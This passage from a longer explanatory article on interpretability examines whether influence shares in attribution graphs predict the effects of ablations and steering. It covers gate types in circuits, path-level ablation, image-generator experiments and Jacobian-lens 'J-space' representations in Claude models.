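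The many interventions that worked, such as replacing "Texas" with "California", were easier tests than these. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes, checked only whether other groups and the answer moved in the expected direction, and used the layer range with the largest effect. A graph can pass such a test and still give the wrong size for almost every effect. The researchers conclude that a graph predicts effects reasonably well a few layers downstream and much worse after many layers. If so, a share is probably more trustworthy for a feature close to the output, such as "say Austin", than for an early feature whose influence must pass through most of the model.

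### One share, three different effects

Even if the replacement model were a perfect copy of the original, a feature's share of influence could differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose feature h fires only if its input exceeds 3, and two sources, u and v, supply 2 each. Then h fires at 4, and each source has half of the influence on it. If a researcher removes either source, the input falls to 2 and h switches off, so removing a source with a 50% share eliminates 100% of h's activation.

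The opposite happens when either source alone is enough. For example, two features, p and q, might each receive 2 from u and 2 from v. Feature p passes on its whole input, so it fires at 4, while q first subtracts 2, so it fires at 2. The answer's logit is p minus q, which is 2. Without u, p falls to 2 and q to 0, so the logit is still 2. Each source again has half of the influence (ignoring q's constant), because it supplies half of the input to both p and q.

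| How the sources combine | Share of u | Lost on removing u | Lost on removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Both needed | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Either is enough | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Giving u 50% of the credit is reasonable in all three rows, and a Shapley value would give the same answer because u and v play identical roles. Reading that share as the effect of removing u, however, assumes that the features add up as in the first row.

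Researchers often push features to negative values, which makes the three cases look alike. Only setting the feature to zero separates them. If u supplies −2 instead of 2, the total input is 0 and the output disappears in every row, so a redundant feature seems as essential as one the model needs.

Smaller supernodes may also need stronger steering. In the acronym graph, the "say _A" group contains a single feature, while "say D_" and similar groups have six. Setting "say _A" to −1 times its usual activity had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to −5 times had a larger one. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak result at −1 partly to the group's small size and partly to its indirect route to the answer, through "say DA_".

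### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues sorted the connections in a real model into these three kinds. They studied circuits, small subgraphs that are enough to perform a task, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes rather than transcoder features. A node that receives input from several others forms an AND gate if it needs all of them, an OR gate if one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each input contributes separately.

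A single kind of intervention can't identify all three. In noising, a researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and replaces one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name. Denoising restores one normal activation in a corrupted run. If a node needs both inputs, corrupting either has a large effect, but restoring only one has no effect. If one input is enough, corrupting one has little effect, but restoring one recovers the node's activation.

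| Gate | The receiving node works if | Noising finds its edges | Denoising finds its edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all inputs are intact | yes | no |
| OR | at least one input is intact | no | yes |
| ADDER | in proportion to the intact inputs | yes | yes |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran both interventions, compared the resulting circuits and labelled each edge accordingly. They then removed one or two edges into the same node in GPT-2 small, using "Alice and Bob"-type sentences, and repeated this 30 times for each receiving node. For AND gates, removing two edges changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two edges had a much larger effect than removing one. The single-edge results partly follow from how the researchers labelled the edges, so the comparison with two edges is better evidence.

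The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates found in GPT-2 small depend on the search method, so there is no single figure for each kind. A greedy search, which tests edges one at a time and keeps those above a threshold, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. Methods that learn a mask over all edges at once found far more ADDER edges. Chen, Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods evaluate each edge by its own effect, which makes them less likely to find AND and OR gates, whose effects depend on several edges jointly.

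ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two. If transcoder features behaved similarly, shares would predict effects fairly well for much of the influence on an answer, but poorly where features are redundant or jointly necessary. The gates' functions suggest where to expect these exceptions. When the researchers matched the gates to the known roles of attention heads in this task, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, as if one were a backup for the other, while AND gates typically joined heads with different roles.

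Redundancy also makes the choice of a circuit partly arbitrary, because a search that finds one of two interchangeable edges can drop the other. Chen, Zhu and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds. With the mask method and circuits of 1,000 edges, circuits found by noising alone differed from one another by an average of about 90 more edges than circuits found by combining both interventions.

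If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabeled as AND edges. The researchers kept the two circuits the same size to limit these errors. Their scheme also has no category for a node that responds to either input alone but not to both together (an XOR gate).

An attribution graph doesn't show any of these distinctions. It shows two incoming edges of 2 for h whether the threshold is 1 or 3, so to tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look up the threshold or remove the sources both separately and together.

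### Removing one path at a time

A flow share adds up paths, while an ordinary ablation removes a node or edge and disturbs every path that uses it. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, measure the effect of a single complete path from the input to the logits. Take a path from a to b to c to the output, and let $f$ be the function each node computes and $x$ its normal input. The method removes a's message and passes on only the change this causes:

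$$\Delta_a = -f_a(x_a), \qquad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \qquad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

The last change goes into the calculation of the logits. No other node receives any of the changes, so the resulting effect on the logits comes only from this path.

If every function is linear, the final change is the product of the weights along the path, as in an attribution graph. This doesn't hold when a function has a threshold. In the example where h needs both sources, removing either the path through u or the path through v turns h off. Each path's effect is therefore the whole output, so the effects add up to 200%.

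A model has too many paths to test them all. Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a cutoff. They assume that a complete path matters no more than the partial path it extends. Thresholds in the model and cancellation can break this assumption, and the search would then discard important paths early.

Brunello and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 small with the "Alice and Bob" task, for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit of 26 attention heads by hand. The search recovered 97.5% of the known nodes but only 47.6% of the known edges, which they attribute to the much larger number of possible edges. Finding the right components is therefore weak evidence that a method has also found the connections between them, which a flow share depends on.

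Brunello and colleagues also entered a public benchmark for circuit discovery. The table gives the circuit performance ratio (higher is better) and, in brackets, the distance between the circuit and the model (lower is better).

| Method | GPT-2, names task | Qwen-2.5, names task |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 (0.75) | 0.28 (0.72) |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.31 (0.69) |
| Path removal | 0.72 (0.28) | 0.42 (0.58) |
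| Path replacement from a corrupted prompt | 2.24 (0.02) | 0.35 (0.57) |
| Edge replacement from a corrupted prompt | 2.30 (0.02) | 1.21 (0.49) |

On GPT-2, replacing a path's content with that of a corrupted prompt worked about as well as the best method in the comparison. On Qwen-2.5, both path methods did poorly. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges in this deeper model, so the low scores may be due more to the search than to the idea of measuring whole paths.

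Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, which divide each node's input into non-negative fractions, are the method in the table most similar to an influence score. They scored well below the best methods on GPT-2 and barely above random edges on Qwen-2.5. Part of the gap comes from the benchmark's use of corrupted prompts, which favours methods that use them too. The routes also measure closeness between vectors instead of transcoder edges, so their result doesn't carry over directly to attribution graphs.

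### A known mechanism

Another check is to build an attribution graph for a task that researchers already understand. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier work had shown that certain MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

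Goodfire took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers and calculated which years each feature promotes for every possible starting year. Several features promote larger numbers. The strongest input to the answer "18" comes from a layer-8 feature that suppresses years up to about 12 and promotes later ones, especially those above 60. Unlike the known neurons, it does this almost regardless of the starting year. Other features work only in a narrow range, and one contributes only when the starting year is 11.

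The feature ranked 14th out of 137 seems to work against the task. It is active for starting years below 27, promotes years in the same low range and suppresses larger ones. For a war that began in 1711, it promotes some correct answers, such as 1718, but it also promotes wrong ones and suppresses most of the correct ones. A high rank in a graph therefore shows that a feature acts strongly on particular logits, not that it contributes to the model's ability. Another highly ranked feature promotes even numbers after odd starting years, which has no obvious connection with the task.

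Goodfire's replication shows that the method finds relevant features without the elaborate experiments of the earlier work. It is a limited test of whether a large share predicts a large effect, because Goodfire ranked the features by direct edges instead of influence scores, took them all from one prompt, and ablated none of them. Goodfire also notes that combining several prompts might have removed some of the distracting features.

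### Shares and interventions in image generators

*DifFRACT* provides some of the clearest tests of large and small shares, though in a different kind of model, FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in four steps. The model's text and image streams exchange information through attention. An image has no counterpart to a logit, so each attribution graph targets a single feature, such as one for cats in the image stream.

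The researchers built graphs for 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature at all four steps. They measured what share of the absolute attribution came from edges that start in the text stream. This share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, and it fell for all 20 targets. If a larger share means a larger effect, changing the text features should matter at the early steps and hardly at all at the late ones.

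An intervention confirmed this. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of 36 images (12 prompts with three random seeds each), while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none. This strongly supports the contrast between a very large and a very small share, but it tests only one concept and gives no reason to read 89.9% as a precise effect. The share also falls less in another generator, SD3.5-medium, where the image stream accounted for only 63.9% at the end.

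A second experiment compared strong and weak sources of the same target. The graph for a feature that responds to reflections has one dominant source, a similar feature one layer earlier. Suppressing this source removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. Suppressing two other features from the same layer, with direct attributions about 1% as large, left all 85 images unchanged.

However, interventions that have little effect separately can have a much larger effect together, so testing them one at a time can miss it. A text feature active on the word "dog" has negative edges to cat features. Reversing it on dog prompts never produced a cat in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features produced a cat in only one. Doing both, with weaker interventions, replaced the dog with a cat in 36.1% of the images, a result that resembles an AND gate.

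The researchers also tested whether a graph is better than simpler statistics for finding useful interventions. The model tends to give objects their usual colour, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. In every condition, the researchers suppressed the image feature for red and three text features. Only the method of choosing the text features differed between conditions. One person labelled 240 images per condition, generated from eight prompts, without knowing which condition each image came from.

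| How the three text features were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| None, only the red feature suppressed | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
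| Picked from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Removing the graph's features produced the requested colour slightly more often than removing the co-active ones, 82.1% against 76.7%, but the difference isn't statistically significant. It destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%. Of the about 33 images where removing the graph's features destroyed the object, 30 came from one prompt, a blue strawberry, which lost the object on every seed. The researchers suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so removing the features that link the two also removes the strawberry.

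The graph's advantage was larger in two other generators. Among images where the unmodified model showed the usual colour, features from the graph corrected the colour in 81.9% for FLUX.1[dev] and 65.7% for SD3.5-medium, compared with 62.7% and 41.4% for co-active features. A vision-language model judged these images. On FLUX.1[schnell], the same kind of judge had found a smaller difference in destroyed objects than the human judge had.

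The colour experiment tests the graph as a source of ideas more than it tests the shares. The researchers picked the three features because they represent associations between an object and the colour red, not because they had the most influence. They also set the features to −80 times their usual activity, whereas a share at best predicts what happens when a feature is set to zero. The graphs are also incomplete. For targets in the image stream, features account for only 46% of the input to the target after pruning, and error nodes account for another 30%.

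## Small share, large effect: verbalizable representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can also measure how much of a model's internal activity a representation makes up, which can differ greatly from its share of the influence on an answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) split the vectors for various concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 into two parts. The smaller part typically held 6% to 7% of a vector's variance, but when they tested the parts separately, it had by far the larger effect on what the model said.

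### Directions that dispose the model to say a word

The small part is made of directions that raise the chance of particular words. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a slight change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the last layer's vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. For slight changes this relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes it. They average the matrix over positions and over 1,000 text samples:

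$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the last vector into logits, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. This method is called the Jacobian lens. Unlike an edge in an attribution graph, which measures an effect on one prompt, the lens averages over many contexts. The direction for "spider" therefore represents a general disposition to say "spider", now or later.

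The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a combination of enough directions could reproduce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that are sums of at most $k$ of these directions, with no negative coefficients. They rarely set $k$ above 25, roughly the number of directions they found active at once. For any other vector, a fitting procedure finds the closest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the difference between the two.

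The lens gives readable words only from about a third of the way through the model. From there on, the J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

### A 6% share and a 59% success rate

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. In one run, the model chose soccer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction at every token position and let the rest of the computation run, the model answered "Rugby".

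This swap shows that the directions affect the answer, but it doesn't show that they matter more than the rest of the representation. To compare the two, the researchers needed concept vectors that didn't come from the lens. They recorded the model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part ($k = 16$) and the remainder, rescaled the two to the same size, and repeated the swaps with each part separately.

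| Swap along | Share of the concept vector's variance | Target among the five likeliest outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The lens direction itself | – | 88% of trials |
| J-space part | 6–7% (median) | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

The way the lens is defined favors the J-space part on this task. The lens directions are averaged gradients. If the logit of "Rugby" depended linearly on the vector, its gradient would be the direction that raises it most per unit of length, and anything at right angles to the gradient would have no effect. Gurnee and colleagues say they expect some connection between the lens and what the model reports because of this definition. The size of the gap is still informative, because an average over 1,000 unrelated texts might have missed the directions that matter on these prompts.

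### Equal size and natural size

Because the researchers rescaled both parts, the experiment compares their effects per unit of length, not how much each contributes at its normal length. The difference can be large. In a hypothetical concept vector of length 10, a J-space part that holds 6.25% of the variance has a length of 2.5, because variance is proportional to the square of length. The remainder, at right angles to it, has a length of about 9.7. Rescaling both to length 10 makes the J-space part four times as long but barely lengthens the remainder.

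| | Natural length | Effect per unit of length | Effect at length 10 | Effect at natural length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 2.5 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Remainder | 9.7 | 0.6 | 6 | 5.8 |

If the target's logit must rise by 10 for the target to enter the top five, the stretched J-space part always raises it enough and the remainder never does. But at natural size, the remainder contributes slightly more. So we can't conclude from success rates of 59% and 5% that the J-space part supplies most of the normal effect.

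Another experiment comes closer to natural proportions. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, added a concept vector while it read the user's message, and asked what it noticed. At the strength that worked best, the J-space part led the model to name the concept almost as often as the lens direction did. The remainder rarely did, even at strengths several times larger. In the invented example, the remainder is about four times as long as the J-space part, but that extra length doesn't seem to be enough to make up the difference, at least for this kind of report.

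The model's weights may explain why a short vector can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of its output with that for random directions. In the layers where the lens works, the MLP amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, but amplified the output directions of individual neurons no more than random ones. If an MLP's output were proportional to the length of its input, the J-space part of the invented vector would produce an output of size 25, and the remainder, if amplified like a random direction, would produce one of size 9.7. Real MLPs are nonlinear and receive all directions at once, so the researchers treat the measured amplification as a first approximation.

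### Holding the J-space fixed

The remainder's 5% could also depend on the J-space. A later layer might detect rugby from the remainder and write "Rugby" into the J-space, which would then determine the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap along the remainder while clamping the relevant J-space coordinates (holding them at their values from an undisturbed run) at every layer and position. The remainder's effect fell to zero in the swap experiment and almost to zero in the implanted-thought experiment.

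This directly tests mediation. In causal mediation analysis terms, the swap is the exposure, the J-space is the mediator, and the clamp isolates the natural direct effect, the part that doesn't need the mediator to change. A share of variance describes how large two parts of a vector are, so it can't show whether one acts through the other.

The clamp is a demanding test for the remainder, though, because it keeps "Soccer" in the J-space at its usual strength, where it still supports the original answer. If the remainder had a direct effect too weak to overcome that support, the trial would still count as a failure. There was also little effect to explain even without the clamp.

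### Unspoken steps in a chain of reasoning

A stronger test uses concepts that don't appear in the model's output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, much as it has to get from Dallas to Texas. The lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

On 50 such prompts, these swaps gave the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues applied swaps at different depths to test whether they changed the answer without changing any reasoning, which could happen if the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8". Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the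 model uses the concept to compute the answer.

They then built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For each concept, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that imply it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split these vectors as before, but with $k = 25$, and tested them on 90 prompts.

| Swap along | Share of variance | New answer comes first | With the J-space part clamped |
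|---|---|---|---|
| J-space part | roughly 10–15% | 61% of trials | – |
| Remainder | roughly 85–90% | 28% | 6% |

Swapping the complete lens directions succeeded in 60% of trials, so the J-space part alone worked just as well. The remainder, however, did much better than in the naming experiment. This may be partly because it kept its greater length, since Gurnee and colleagues don't mention any rescaling in this test. The tasks and measures of success also differ, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling.

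The clamp removed 22 of the remainder's 28 percentage points. This supports the claim that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space, but 22/28 isn't strictly a proportion mediated, because each trial either reaches the threshold or misses it, so the percentages don't add up like effects on a logit.

Size still matters within the J-space. In another test, the researchers applied the same swap, such as France for China, to prompts about capitals, languages and continents. They did the same with months, animals and numbers. Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Success depended on how strongly the original concept was present in the J-space before the swap. Countries had the strongest presence, and 42 of their 48 swaps worked. Number words had the weakest, and none of their swaps worked at normal strength. Comparing sizes can therefore be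 useful among representations of the same kind, even though it fails between the J-space part and the remainder.

### An attribution graph with words as nodes

Gurnee and colleagues also built an attribution graph from these directions, for the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=". Its nodes are the active lens directions at each layer and position, so each node is labelled with a word or number. A remainder node collects everything else at that layer and position, like an error node in a transcoder graph. They traced each edge back one layer with attention patterns and normalisation frozen, as Kamath and colleagues did in their residual-stream graphs.

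Most of the influence on the output flows through remainder nodes. The researchers therefore treat the graph as partial and consider it much less complete than graphs made with trained dictionaries. It still shows successive nodes for 21, 42 and 49, in the order the calculation requires. The 42 node receives input from the 21 node and from one for "doubled", which suggests that the model combines the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation.

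The edge from "doubled" to 42 is relatively weak, but when the researchers replaced "doubled" with "tripled", the model's top answer changed from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7, and replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The two swaps to 63 gave different answers because the model applied different operations to the number afterwards.

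The weak edge and the strong swap measure different things. An edge is the effect of one node on another with attention frozen. The swap changed the concept at every token position across the upper half of the layers, through every route at once, and replaced it with a competitor instead of only removing it. The fitting procedure also adds uncertainty because lens directions overlap. Several combinations can describe the same activity almost equally well, and the procedure may first pick a direction close to the correct one. The 21 node, for example, includes directions for 26 and 29.

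In the graph, most influence is in the remainder, and in the clamping tests, the remainder works through the J-space. These findings are compatible because a single path can pass through both the remainder and the J-space, as with f and g in the small graph worked by hand. For example, the remainder at one layer might feed "42" at the next, and "42" might then feed the answer.

Some of the calculation also seems to bypass the named nodes. Swapping 17 or 4 had essentially no effect on the answer, and the 21 node appears in the graph with the sum already computed. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space. A concept can therefore be necessary for an answer even if swapping its lens direction has no measurable effect.

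### The same representation on different tasks

To test how much the model depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token position over a band of layers. They kept the directions for tokens already among the ten most likely outputs, so that the ablation would disturb the model's reasoning and not just delete its answer. Sonnet 4.5 normally solves almost all of their two-step questions, but its accuracy dropped to nearly zero with the widest band. On ordinary text, the same kind of ablation changed the prediction much less at most positions.

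Fourteen tasks showed a similar division. Even the heaviest ablation had essentially no effect on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given passage. Performance on translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of the unablated Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold.

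Averaging over such tasks would hide what the J-space does, and averaging over the uses of a single concept can hide it too. In one experiment the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language, and changed "Peseta" to "Franc" when the task was to name the country's currency before the euro. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, swaps changed the answer in nearly every trial where the model had to name the language or infer something from it, and had almost no effect when it had to continue the text or notice a sentence in another language.

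The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues used sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating "France" early in the range of layers where the lens works left the model able to name France, but raised the failure rate about fivefold when the task was to name a different country. Testing only the first task would have made the early representation seem unimportant.

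Gurnee and colleagues describe tasks that don't need the J-space as automatic, but acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks those will be. They suggest defining an automatic task in a language model as one that doesn't depend on the J-space. Automatic tasks would then survive the ablation by definition, so the evidence lies in the results for particular tasks.

### Concepts without a single token

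The lens has directions only for single tokens, so a concept whose name takes several tokens may end up largely in the remainder. "Blackmail", for instance, shows up as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried extending the lens by deriving a direction for a whole word from passages where that word would come next. Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the directions for the names' first tokens did not. The remainder can therefore contain concepts that the model uses in its reasoning, and their true share may be higher than the lens measures.

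The measured share also depends on how researchers define variance. A further extension, which describes Haiku 4.5's activity with short phrases, explained an average of 31% of the variance after whitening. Whitening rescales activity so that it varies equally in every direction. This gives more weight to directions in which activity normally varies little, and could by itself change the share considerably. The 31% isn't directly comparable with the 10% limit for Sonnet 4.5, because the model, dictionary and measure all differ.

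Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, suspect that the count of about 25 active directions overstates the number of concepts, because several of the words often describe the same object or scene. (The two neuroscientists discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress.) An experiment with word lists supports them. After the model had read a few animal names, most of the other animals on the list also appeared in the lens, including ones it hadn't reached yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at any one time across all the layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

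One idea can be spread across many directions, which lowers each direction's share, just as feature splitting does in a large transcoder dictionary. Ablating only the "shark" direction might leave "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in place.
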